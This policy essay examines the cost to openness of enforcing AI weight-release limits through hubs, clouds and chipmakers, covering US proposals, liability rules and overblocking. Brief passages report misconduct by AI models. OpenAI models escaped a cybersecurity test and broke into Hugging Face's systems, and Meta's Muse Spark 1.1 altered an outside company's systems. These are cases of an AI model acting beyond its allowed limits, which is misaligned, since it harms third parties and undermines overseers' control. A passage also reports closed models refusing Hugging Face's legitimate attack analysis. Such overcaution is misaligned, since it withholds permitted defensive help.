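# What It Would Cost Openness to Enforce AI Release Limits Through Hubs, Clouds and Chipmakers

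## How hubs, clouds and chipmakers could be made to enforce release limits

A release limit is a rule that forbids developers to publish the weights of certain AI models, or lets them share the weights only with approved recipients. A government can apply such a rule to developers and also to intermediaries, the firms that store, transmit or run other people's models or supply the hardware. Most users depend on only a few of these firms, so this approach is called chokepoint enforcement. American officials considered such measures in 2025, dropped them, and took them up again in July 2026 after the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced a model that came close to the best American ones.

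### Weights, and how open they can be

Training a model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds to users. Anyone with the weights, standard software and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. A model has open weights if its developer publishes them. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of Mistral and DeepSeek, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that open weights come without the full training code or data, so a downloader can use and alter the model but could not rebuild it from scratch.

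Openness comes in degrees. Someone who downloads a model's weights has a copy that nobody can later switch off. Permission to modify the model lets people train it on their own data, compress it or merge it with another, and each result is a derivative model. Permission to redistribute lets them share these derivatives. Openness can also include the freedom to do all this anonymously.

A developer can grant some of these freedoms and withhold others. Under gated access, only applicants whom the developer or the hosting site approves receive the file. A licence may permit download but forbid redistribution. Users reach a closed model only through the developer's own service, so they receive answers but not the file, and the developer can see who is using it.

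### Why attention moves from developers to intermediaries

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in a July 2026 post on the company's website that guardrails and monitoring are very hard to apply to open weights, and that nobody can withdraw the weights after release. Even Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which opposes restrictions, grants that released weights pass beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace. Any control therefore has to act before publication, or on the channels that distribute copies and the machines that run them.

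Control before publication works only if every developer capable of building a dangerous model withholds it. Suppose that ten developers can each build such a model, and that each has a one-in-ten chance of publishing the weights. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9^10). With twenty developers, it is about 88 per cent. Real developers do not decide independently, but that may not help, because once one has published, the others have much less reason to withhold similar models.

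In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic kept their strongest models closed, while Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July and promised to release its weights on the 27th. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites a report by Britain's AI Security Institute that put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, depending on the measure. With a gap that small, restraint by the leading American companies delays the open release of comparable models only by months. Their Chinese competitors do not have the same reasons for restraint. Uren quotes a product director at the Chinese developer Z.ai, who explained that his company had to be open for people to use its models at all.

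Washington cannot order Moonshot to withhold a file, but it can give orders to the American companies through which most Americans would obtain or run that file. Beijing could order Moonshot to withhold it, and has since proposed new export controls on AI. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke interprets the proposal as showing that Beijing can stop the outflow of open models, but sees no sign that it is doing so now.

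### What enforcement would ask of each layer

A model hub is a website where developers upload models for others to find and download. Hugging Face is the largest, and Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying the company. A government could require a hub to screen uploads before they appear, remove a model after someone reports it, or keep the model's page up but release the files only to applicants who qualify.

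A hub can easily screen for exact copies by computing a digital fingerprint of each file and comparing it with a list. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and users often change weights for ordinary reasons, such as fitting a model onto a smaller machine. A rule limited to exact copies would miss nearly everything people make from a covered model, so drafters also try to cover derivatives. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, Section 1651 of the Senate's defence authorisation bill would cover models substantially derived from restricted ones by fine-tuning, distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), compression or merging. The section concerns military purchasing and places no duty on hubs, but a hub under a similar definition would have to establish the ancestry of each upload, partly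 on the uploader's word. If the rule depended on capability instead, the hub would have to test what each model can do. Removing models only on notice avoids that work but leaves each model available until somebody complains.

Cloud companies rent out computers in two ways. Many offer popular open models ready to use. Because they choose the weights and run them, they know which models they are serving and could easily obey a duty to refuse listed ones. Airbnb told Reuters that it uses its few Chinese models only through approved American service providers, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, so a refusal by those providers would immediately end that use. Other customers rent a bare machine and load their own weights onto it. In that case the company can see the account and how busy the processor is, but it could enforce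 a list of forbidden models only by inspecting the customer's work.

The alternative is to check the customer instead of the model. A Commerce Department rule on remote access to advanced chips, in force since 19 November 2026, applies this approach to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies (VOA, *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026).

Chipmakers are the furthest removed from the model because they never handle its weights. They can refuse to sell to certain buyers or build controls into the hardware. The proposed Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking for exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in 2026, and Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* notes a companion version in the Senate's defence bill. Location tracking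 would not show what a chip computes. To block particular weights, a chip would have to recognise them, as a hub would, but with less information.

Limits on chips mainly affect models that don't exist yet. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or longer if it loses all its overseas computing, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. That loss would delay every model the company makes, including harmless ones, but it wouldn't affect weights already in circulation, which run on chips that people already own.

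### The American proposals of 2025 and 2026

The American proposals concern Chinese models, and their sponsors have worried about dependence and intellectual property at least as much as about dangerous capabilities. They are still the closest real-world test of enforcing release limits through hubs, clouds and chipmakers. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the White House considered an executive order in 2025 under which American companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach. This is a strong form of host liability. No host can inspect a model's billions of weights and certify that they contain no hidden flaw, so hosts would have had to take on the risk of flaws in another company's product, and a prudent host might well have dropped sound models along with doubtful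 ones. It is unclear from Axios' short description whether "host" meant only a cloud that runs a model or also a hub that stores the file.

The Commerce Department meanwhile considered putting several Chinese AI developers on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations with which Americans need a licence to trade in controlled goods and technology. Axios' source expected a listing to cut off American access in practice. Formally, the list governs what Americans supply to a named firm, so it would affect weights the firm has already published only indirectly, and the effect would depend largely on how nervous American hosts became. The department also circulated draft rules based on its powers over supply chains, and two security offices discussed an advisory that would have discouraged companies from using the models. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped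 all four efforts. The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, citing Reuters, reports that an interagency committee had approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies before the administration held off.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 reopened the matter. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of covertly distilling American models on a large scale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations were options. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, responded to pressure for a ban by accusing the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors.

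The industry letter appeared on 24 July with 25 signatories. They included Hugging Face, the largest hub; Microsoft, which runs one of the largest clouds; and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. These firms would have had to enforce a release limit, and they were asking the government not to impose one. Google and OpenAI also signed, which left Anthropic as the most prominent holdout, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). OpenAI's signature is a little surprising, because Axios had published *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) two days earlier.

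In August the administration retreated from the options that senior officials had debated: sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on business between American cloud companies and the Chinese makers of open models. After the outcry, officials turned to making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which relays the New York Times. The administration's voluntary framework for reviewing new models, finished the same month, explicitly states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reported. Axios added that the hosting order and the Entity List remained available.

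Later proposals have mostly concerned purchasing and publicity.

| Measure | Whom it would bind | What brings a model under it | Last reported position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order on hosting liability | American companies that host the model | Chinese origin | Dropped in 2025, still possible in August 2026 | Axios |
| Entity List designation | Americans who deal with the developer | The developer's name on the list | No listing over distillation by mid-October 2026 | Zhou |
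| Ban on cloud business with Chinese makers | American cloud companies | Chinese developer | Set aside in August 2026 | The Decoder |
| China FIREWALL Act | Federal agencies and, through them, their software suppliers | A developer that is a "foreign entity of concern" | Introduced on 1 October 2026 | Zhou |
| Section 1651 of the Senate defence bill | The Department of Defense | Association with listed Chinese companies, or derivation from their models | Proposed, not law in October 2026 | Zhou |
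| Public disclosure of Chinese models in use | American companies that use them | Chinese origin | Under discussion in November 2026 | Hindustan Times |

All of these depend on who made a model rather than what it can do, so a dangerous model from Meta would pass through every one.

No country is known to enforce a capability-based limit on published weights through hubs, clouds or chipmakers. American officials had still taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies by November 2026, Hindustan Times reported. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of certain advanced models but exempted published ones. When the US government rescinded the rule in November 2026, it admitted that the rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. China's export controls on open models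 are still a proposal. Evidence about the costs of enforcement must therefore come largely from other fields.

### The case for enforcement, and the replies

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, has made the fullest argument that a ban could work, though he opposes banning open models as a class. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) calls that "a terrible idea". He starts from the premise that open and closed models pose similar risks in ordinary use, and his example is Meta, whose closed Muse Spark 1.1 altered an outside company's systems during a security test. He sees no reason to exempt Muse Spark 1.2 from the same testing merely because Meta plans to publish its weights. On his argument, the government must be able to ban models that fail, because developers could otherwise ignore the results, and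 it needs some way to keep banned weights from users.

MacCarthy argues that American law can enforce release limits because it can reach the companies people depend on to use a model. Anyone who wants the weights must get them from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on the servers of a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft. He is responding to the usual objection that the limits can't be enforced, and quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says a ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers while bad actors abroad simply downloaded the weights. Some copies would survive underground, but MacCarthy expects ordinary users to avoid them as they avoid the rest of the dark web. He also notes that governments outlaw guns and copyright infringement knowing that some people will break the law. For hubs and clouds abroad, he proposes international cooperation, especially with China,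 and would make compliance with American safety rules a condition of entering the American market.

MacCarthy states his factual premise too strongly. Users can pass files to each other directly, and he himself describes open weights as something people run on their own or rented machines. The claim holds for most users and for the largest models, which few people have the hardware to run. That may be enough if the danger comes from many careless or opportunistic users, but it is much less reassuring if the danger comes from a few capable and determined ones.

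The industry letter, which predates MacCarthy's article by three weeks, contains the main reply to it. The signatories argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable power, and that open weights let many independent teams find and repair faults. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a handful of them creates single points of failure. They want protections tied to demonstrated harms and warn against premature restrictions. Some of them also have a financial interest in open models. Zhou notes that Nvidia sells more chips when such models spread. The letter only partly answers MacCarthy, because it opposes prohibiting open weights in general and does not address his narrower case of a particular model that has failed a test.

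Amodei accepts part of each position. He writes that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argues that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not reduce misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He instead supports keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He doubts the letter's claim that broad access favours defenders, because in biology a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence takes years even in the best case.

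Amodei's chip policy would use hardware mainly to stop authoritarian governments from building the strongest models, and only indirectly to prevent misuse. None of his three measures would require a hub or a cloud to block anything. But mandatory testing still leaves open MacCarthy's question of what happens when a model fails and its developer publishes it anyway. Amodei answers that testing would have to be global, with the Chinese government's cooperation. If China did cooperate, hubs and clouds would have far less to enforce.

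### The cost of the limit and the cost of enforcing it

Much of this argument does not distinguish between two kinds of loss. The first comes from the release limit itself, since lawful users would go without the covered model even if every developer complied voluntarily and no intermediary did anything. The second is the additional loss from making hubs, clouds and chipmakers enforce the limit. For example, a hub might remove a model that the rule does not cover, or a cloud might demand identity documents from people who never wanted the covered model.

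Let V₀ be the value that lawful users get from models with no release limit, V₁ the value with a limit that all developers obey voluntarily, and V₂ the value with the same limit enforced through intermediaries. The limit reduces the value to lawful users by V₀ − V₁, and enforcement reduces it by a further V₁ − V₂. This further reduction is a net figure: if some lawful users still obtain the covered model another way, V₂ rises a little, but the limit also achieves less.

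An incident at Hugging Face shows the difference between losses caused by a release limit and losses caused by enforcing it. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack code. According to Uren, it then ran Z.ai's open GLM 5.2 on its own hardware to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and finished in hours what would usually take days. If a release limit had covered GLM 5.2, the limit itself would have caused the loss of that help. Enforcement would have caused the same loss if the limit had covered some other model and a hub had taken down GLM 5.2 because it could not tell the two apart or did not want to take the risk.

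Enforcing a limit on some users can also cut off others, as happened in the United States in June 2026, though with closed models and with the developer itself as gatekeeper. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide, including Americans, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026).

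The sorting would be even harder for open weights, because users don't need an account to get the file. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to identify their customers and so destroy the core of open access. Whether identity checks are a burden of the limit or of its enforcement depends on who checks whom. If a limit allows approved researchers to have the weights, someone has to approve them, and even a developer who complied willingly would have to check who they were, so those checks are part of the limit. When a cloud company runs the same checks on everyone who rents a large machine, whatever they plan to run on it, the extra burden comes from enforcement.

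## Why a liable host removes more than the law requires

A host that is liable for other people's models, as American companies would have been under the hosting order of 2025, has a reason to remove even lawful models. Legal scholars explained why in the 1990s and 2000s, writing about hosts of web pages and forum posts. Their reasoning depends on who benefits from an item and who is held liable if it proves illegal, so most of it also applies to model weights.

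### Collateral censorship

The legal scholar Michael Meyerson coined the term collateral censorship in 1995 for the silencing of one person's communications by another private party. In *Free Speech Is a Triangle*, Balkin (2018) adds that the government targets one party, A, to control the speech of another, B, by ordering A to block B or pay a fine. Balkin sees no special problem if A is B's employer or book publisher, since the law can assume that A will defend what it chose to produce. An internet company has no comparable attachment to the many strangers who use its service. Losing a few of them would do it little harm, while repeated liability for what they post could seriously damage its business.

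*Censorship by Proxy* (Kreimer 2006) describes the same practice. Like MacCarthy, Kreimer notes that intermediaries are easier for governments to reach than their users are, and he adds that the intermediaries then bear most of the cost of policing.

Liability for speech makes speakers cautious, as well as the intermediaries that carry their work. Wu (2011), in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, therefore argues that the distinctive harm occurs when an intermediary suppresses material that its author would have published under the same law. With AI models, this happens when a hub won't carry a lawful model that its developer is willing to publish.

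### Why hosts and developers weigh the same risk differently

A hub gains very little from any one model. Hugging Face lets people share models for free and earns money from extra services, such as running models for customers (Gorwa and Veale, 2023, *Moderating Model Marketplaces*). By August 2023 it held more than 300,000 model repositories, and losing an obscure one would hardly have affected its income.

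The hub bears the penalty if it keeps a model that turns out to break the rule, but it knows less than the developer about how likely that is. Wu notes that a speaker is closer to the facts and has more time to gather evidence, while an intermediary has to judge a lot of material quickly. The gap may be wider for models, because a hub often cannot see the training data and, as Gorwa and Veale point out, a problem may appear only after many people have started using the model.

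Most of a model's value goes to people other than the hub. Wu notes that authors do not collect the full value of their work either, and that this does not exempt them from liability. But the imbalance matters because it is greater for the host. An author may want a reputation, or just to be heard, and will take some legal risk to get it. Developers who give weights away may have similar motives, but the hub gets none of those rewards.

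A host with these incentives removes models whose legality is in doubt, even ones it thinks are probably legal. Kreimer observes that dropping a marginal website is almost always cheaper than hiring a lawyer, and that a cautious host may drop a customer even when the expected loss is no greater than the expected gain. In his example, Pennsylvania officials asked internet providers to block some 400 web addresses that allegedly held child pornography. In every case but one, the providers complied without waiting for a court ruling, and they also cut off about 1.2 million innocent sites.

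### The removal threshold: a hypothetical example

Suppose, for illustration, that a hub earns $5 a year from a model and would pay a $1 million penalty if the model turned out to violate a release limit. If the chance of that happening within the year is more than 5 in a million, the expected penalty exceeds the $5 in earnings, and the hub does better by removing the model.

If the model is worth $10,000 a year to society and a violation does $1 million of harm, removal benefits society only when the annual chance of a violation exceeds 1 in 100. The hub earns only $5 a year from the model, so it removes the model once that chance exceeds 5 in a million. Between those two thresholds, it removes models that society would do better to keep. For example, a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a violation has an expected harm of $1,000 a year. Removing it loses society $9,000 a year but leaves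 the hub $995 better off. The hub also has no reason to investigate the model's actual risk, since any check costing more than $5 a year would exceed what the model brings in.

In general, let p be the probability of a violation, b the host's annual income from the model, F the penalty, V the model's annual value to society and H the harm from a violation. The host removes the model if p is above b/F, but society would want it removed only if p is above V/H. In the example, the penalty equals the harm, yet the thresholds are 2,000 times apart because the host receives only one two-thousandth of the model's value. A penalty of $500 would make the thresholds equal, but no legislature could set that penalty model by model, because nobody knows V in advance.

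Overblocking is not always a mistake by this standard. Removing a model with a 1-in-50 chance of violating the limit benefits society on average, even though 49 out of 50 such models comply with the limit.

The gap also depends heavily on the size of the harm. If a violation did $1 billion of harm, society's threshold would fall to 10 in a million, close to the hub's 5. At $10 billion it would be 1 in a million, and the hub would remove too little. Advocates of release limits often have disasters in mind, so they could reasonably reply that they want hubs to be cautious. But a covered model does not cause a disaster just by being on a hub. If one violation in 1,000 led to $1 billion of harm, the average harm per violation would be $1 million again, and the original gap would return. The case for or against a cautious host therefore depends largely on how often a violation would end in disaster,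 and there is little evidence about that.

### How the liability rule changes the choice

The example assumes strict liability, under which the host pays for any violation regardless of what it knew. The same hub would treat the 1-in-1,000 model differently under other liability rules.

| Liability rule | When the host pays | Its likely choice about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Whenever it carried a covered model | Removes it, or refuses it at upload |
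| Liability after notice | If it kept a covered model after a complaint | Keeps it until someone complains, then removes it |
| Negligence | If it failed to take reasonable care | Keeps it if the required checks are clear and cheap |
| Immunity | Never | Keeps it unless it has business reasons to remove it |

Liability after notice gives great power to whoever complains. A complaint exposes the hub to the penalty without making the model any more dangerous, and the hub still has the same $5 reason to resist. Wu warns that people could have true but unflattering comments removed just by objecting to them. Kreimer reports that when the voting-machine maker Diebold used copyright claims to suppress disclosures of flaws in its machines, most internet providers complied, even though the claims were plainly improper.

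In theory, a negligence rule leads to fewer unnecessary removals than strict liability, because a host that takes reasonable care escapes the penalty even if it misses a covered model. If reasonable care means comparing each file's fingerprint with an official list, the check costs almost nothing and the hub keeps everything that passes. If it means a $200 test of capabilities, the hub drops every model that earns less than $200, whether or not the model is safe. If courts decide only afterwards what was reasonable, a cautious hub may behave much as it would under strict liability.

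A hub's task also depends on what the law requires it to know. Gorwa and Veale distinguish a model's intended uses, the misuses that have actually occurred, and its potential or likely uses, and compare these with legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability. A hub can often find the intended use in the developer's documentation, but a capability-based release limit concerns potential use, which few hubs have the expertise and evidence to judge.

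Wu accepts that an intermediary should not be immune when the law imposes a duty that makes sense only for intermediaries. A fine for failing to compare uploads with the official list would fit this exception, since the hub can avoid it by running the comparison. A fine for carrying a covered model, regardless of what checks the hub had run, would again give the hub a reason to remove more than the law requires.

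### What American and European law now provides

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives online services close to full immunity. Courts may not treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), they have applied this rule even to services that knew of a defamatory post and left it up. Wu lists exceptions for federal criminal law, intellectual property and communications privacy, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* adds sex-trafficking law.

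How Section 230 applies to model weights is unsettled, and most of the debate has concerned what chatbots write. Chinmayi Sharma of Fordham Law School told Fortune (2025) that the statute was meant to cover users' statements, not material that platforms generate themselves. A hub that only stores a file has a better claim to immunity than a chatbot's operator, because the uploader supplied the file. The claim is weaker if the hub also runs the model for visitors, as Hugging Face does for some models, because the hub's service then produces the output. Promoting models, for example through a list of trending models like Hugging Face's, may also weaken the claim. According to the Mass Law Blog, a federal appeals court in *Anderson v. TikTok* treated a platform's algorithmic recommendations as its own speech, which Section 230 does not protect.

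These doubts matter less for a national release limit than they might seem to, because Section 230 is an ordinary statute. Congress could pass another one making hosts liable for weights, or could use criminal penalties, which the immunity already excludes. States have less room, because Section 230 overrides inconsistent state law. A president acting alone would have a different difficulty. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, points out that the main emergency-powers statute exempts informational materials, and that courts relied on this exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

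The Constitution may also limit the liability that Congress can impose on hubs. Tushnet (2012) argues that the First Amendment leaves Congress fairly free to choose a liability regime for intermediaries. Keller asks whether it restricts laws that push platforms to silence legal speech, and looks for guidance in Supreme Court cases about bookshops. In one, *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court struck down strict liability for booksellers who stocked obscene books, reasoning that booksellers would then sell only what they had inspected. Strict liability for hubs would be open to the same objection if courts regard model weights as protected speech.

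For copyright, by contrast, Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 gives hosts a safe harbour from liability only if they promptly remove material once they know of an infringement or receive a proper notice. They must also have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. *Jawboning in Plain Sight* (2024), a study by the think tank R Street, objects that hosts must act on a mere accusation, before any court has found wrongdoing, or risk an expensive lawsuit. Uploaders can file a counter-notice, but their material may still be offline for two weeks or more.

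Section 512 would not protect a hub that broke a release limit, though legislators might copy its design. Section 512 could already matter for model weights that contain copyrighted text. Gorwa and Veale cite research showing that GPT-J, an open language model, had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training data. They argue that if users can easily extract such text, the hub is in effect hosting it, just as it would be if the text were in a compressed file.

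The European Union's Digital Services Act also gives hosts conditional protection, but it covers every kind of illegal content. A host is not liable for what its users store if it does not know the content is illegal and acts quickly once it finds out. Governments may not impose a general duty to monitor. A notice establishes knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. If model weights count as illegal content at all, a notice about an exact copy of a listed model would easily meet that test, but a complaint that a fine-tuned model is too capable in virology probably would not.

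Gorwa and Veale find that the Act is oriented towards social media and fits hubs poorly. Its main provisions apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and GitHub, the largest site for sharing software, claimed only 11 to 12 million in 2023. Smaller hubs must still enforce their own terms proportionately. In Britain, the law on child abuse imagery covers data that someone could convert into an indecent image, and Gorwa and Veale have no doubt that some generative models would qualify. A host may therefore already be liable for the weights of that narrow class of models.

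### Market pressure, insurance and the cheapest preventer

Hosts can lose users if they remove too much. The law professor Douglas Lichtman argued that subscribers would punish an overcautious internet provider by moving to another. Kreimer partly agrees but replies that users often do not know what a provider has blocked and find it hard to switch. Secrecy is less of a problem with hubs, since a developer will notice that a model has vanished and can complain in public. However, every hub in the country would face the same penalty, so moving to a domestic rival would achieve little. In the example, if removing the model also cost the hub $500 in goodwill, its threshold would rise to about 1 in 2,000, still some twenty times lower than society's. A hub could lose far more by removing a famous model, so hubs would probably over-remove mainly obscure models by little-known developers.

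Lichtman and Eric Posner also suggested that a provider could keep a risky customer and charge more. A fee of about $1,000 a year would cover the hub's expected loss on the 1-in-1,000 model. Someone who gives a model away may have no income to pay that fee with, even though society gains ten times that amount from the model. Kreimer adds that providers would have to set such fees by category, so careful customers would pay for careless ones and some would leave, raising the fee for the rest. A host also cannot plausibly insure itself against a criminal conviction.

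Another reason to make intermediaries responsible is the law-and-economics principle that the law should give a duty to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Ronald Mann and Seth Belzley used this principle in 2005 to assess liability for internet intermediaries. Stout applies it to AI, but he favours giving the duty to firms that let customers' software send requests to a model they run, rather than to hubs. These firms can see how accounts are opened, who pays and what the requests look like, while a hub sees only the download. A hub can probably still prevent harm from exact copies of listed models at the lowest cost, because recognising them costs it almost nothing. The developer is usually better placed to judge what a new model can do.

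Even where the hub can prevent harm at the lowest cost, that does not determine how large its penalty should be. A hub that pays for all the harm from the models it hosts but receives almost none of the benefit will remove too much, however cheaply it can act.

An immune hub can leave too much online. It has no legal reason to remove even a model with a 1-in-20 chance of violating the limit, although the expected harm of $50,000 is five times the model's value. Hosts sometimes act without legal pressure. In 2022 a YouTuber uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from a notoriously hateful message board, to Hugging Face. The chief executive was at first willing to keep it online with more warnings and without the tools that let visitors run it in a browser. The company later blocked access completely, though it had no content policy for such a case. But prominent researchers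 had publicly condemned GPT-4chan, and a dangerous model that nobody has noticed would bring no such pressure.

Tushnet suggests considering ways to deter intermediaries from interfering with lawful speech. If the hub in the example owed the developer $10,000 whenever it removed a lawful model, its threshold for removal would be roughly 1 in 100, almost exactly society's. American law gives uploaders very little protection against such removals. According to the essay *Who Do You Sue*, lawsuits to make platforms carry users' posts have consistently failed, in some cases because courts held that such an order would violate the platform's own First Amendment rights. Hugging Face's first terms of service, from 2021, allowed it to remove anything at its sole discretion if it had "a concern" about the content.

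## Overblocking of harmless models

A hub overblocks when it removes or refuses a model that the release limit does not cover, and underblocks when it leaves up a model that the limit covers. Removing a harmless model is not overblocking if the limit plainly covers it, because the limit itself causes that loss.

Overblocking has three main causes. The first is vague rules. If a law covers models "substantially derived" from a listed one and nobody knows how much derivation is substantial, hubs will remove some models that a court would have allowed. The second is inaccurate tests, which wrongly indicate that a model has a certain ability or ancestry. The third is cautious hosts, which earn so little from any one model that they remove even those they think are probably lawful. These causes need separate fixes, because clearer wording does not make a test more accurate, and an accurate test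 does not help if a host finds it cheaper to remove a model than to test it.

### Why models are hard to classify

Gorwa and Veale consider AI models among the trickiest things platforms have ever had to moderate, because a model can contain unlawful content and also be an open-ended tool. A host can compare an uploaded photograph with known illegal ones. A model that has memorised a copyrighted book is a little like that photograph, but it also does whatever its users ask, lawful or not. A host that judged models by what someone could do with them would find some unlawful use for almost every capable model.

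Judging a model by its training data can lead to a different decision than judging it as a tool. The developers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, trained it on part of a huge image collection in which Stanford researchers later found child abuse material. Critics objected to the model because of that data. When IEEE Spectrum asked the model-sharing site Civitai about the model in 2024, a spokesperson replied that the site did not know what the training data were and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse.

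Gorwa and Veale take their cases from Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, including GPT-4chan, a model that produced hateful text and that Hugging Face blocked. The model's maker reported that it scored higher than ordinary language models on a benchmark of truthful answers, a result that researchers might well have wanted to examine.

GitHub faced a similar problem in 2019 with DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. The developer withdrew the app after a public outcry, but others posted versions of its code. GitHub removed copies under its rules against sexually obscene material. Few people would call the removal a harmful mistake, but GitHub was applying a rule about content to a program that was objectionable because of what it did.

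Civitai once allowed models that imitated real people but forbade sexual images of them. A visitor could still download a model of an actress and another trained on pornography, neither of which broke the rules by itself, and combine them at home. Under pressure from payment processors, Civitai later banned all models of real people, and users moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. A blanket ban is much easier to apply, but it also blocks models used for harmless portraits.

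Hosts can sometimes rely on what uploaders say about their models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) analysed the descriptive data attached to models on Hugging Face and Civitai, and identified almost 35,000 downloadable variants made to imitate particular people, which users had downloaded almost 15 million times. Hosts can search names and descriptions easily, but uploaders can easily change them. Benjamin Shultz of the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, told WIRED that sample images for such models on Hugging Face had become more suggestive than explicit, probably because uploaders realised that explicit ones might attract moderators.

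### Copies, fine-tunes and merges

Derivative models make classification even harder. Suppose a regulator restricts a large language model, M, because it gives expert help with dangerous pathogens. The regulator could write an ancestry rule, which covers M and everything substantially derived from it, or a capability rule, which covers any model that scores above a set threshold on a test of pathogen knowledge.

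A compressed copy of M is the easiest case. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size and usually reduces the model's ability only slightly. Both rules should cover the copy, but a hub that compares only fingerprints will miss it. Extreme compression may weaken the model enough to put it below the capability mark, but the ancestry rule still covers it.

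Suppose a hospital trains M further on radiology reports and publishes it. The hospital's purpose is harmless, but the ancestry rule covers its model, and the capability rule probably does too, because training on one subject often leaves much of a model's other knowledge in place. A hub would be correct to remove the model under either rule, and the hospital's loss would be a result of the limit itself. The removal would be overblocking if the hospital had started from a smaller, unrestricted model in the same family and the hub removed the hospital's version because the names were similar.

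A merge combines the weights of several models, sometimes by averaging them. If M contributes a tenth of the average, it is unclear whether the ancestry rule covers the merge until somebody defines "substantially". Deciding whether the capability rule covers it requires a test, since nobody can reliably work out from the proportions which abilities have survived.

Researchers also publish models whose refusals they have removed, for example to study how refusal works. An unrestricted model, N, might contain a lot of knowledge about pathogens but refuse to discuss them. It would score low on a test that simply asks it questions. With its refusals removed, it would score high on the same test without having learned anything new. A rule based on the answers a model readily gives users would cover only the altered version, while a rule based on the model's knowledge should have covered N from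 the start, which would mean the first test was wrong. A hub can't decide for itself which reading is correct, and a cautious one would probably remove both models.

### Screening three million models

Even an accurate screen flags many harmless models when the models it is meant to catch are rare. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report by the European non-profit AI Forensics, says that Hugging Face hosted more than 2.9 million models in July 2026. Suppose a hub hosts 3 million models, a release limit covers 300 of them, and the hub's screen is right 99 per cent of the time for covered and harmless models alike. The screen would flag about 297 covered models and about 30,000 harmless ones.

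The screen flags 297 of the 300 covered models. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 2,999,700 harmless models, or about 30,000, so only about 1 flag in 100 is correct. For half the flags to be correct, the screen could wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 10,000 harmless models.

The hub could check each flagged model again, but at $200 each, as in the earlier example of a capability test, 30,000 checks would cost $6 million. Those models would bring in $150,000 a year, at $5 each, so a hub that cared only about money would delete them all. A cheap second screen would help more. If it were also right 99 per cent of the time and its errors were independent of the first screen's, both screens would flag about 300 harmless models and 294 covered ones. In practice the errors would probably overlap, because if one test wrongly flags a harmless virology model, another is likely to do the same.

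A low share of correct flags does not by itself prove that the screen does more harm than good. With the earlier illustrative figures, each harmless model is worth $10,000 a year to society and each violation does $1 million of harm. Deleting everything flagged would then destroy about $300 million of value a year and prevent about $297 million of harm. Changing either assumption would shift this balance a lot, and most obscure models are surely worth far less than $10,000 a year.

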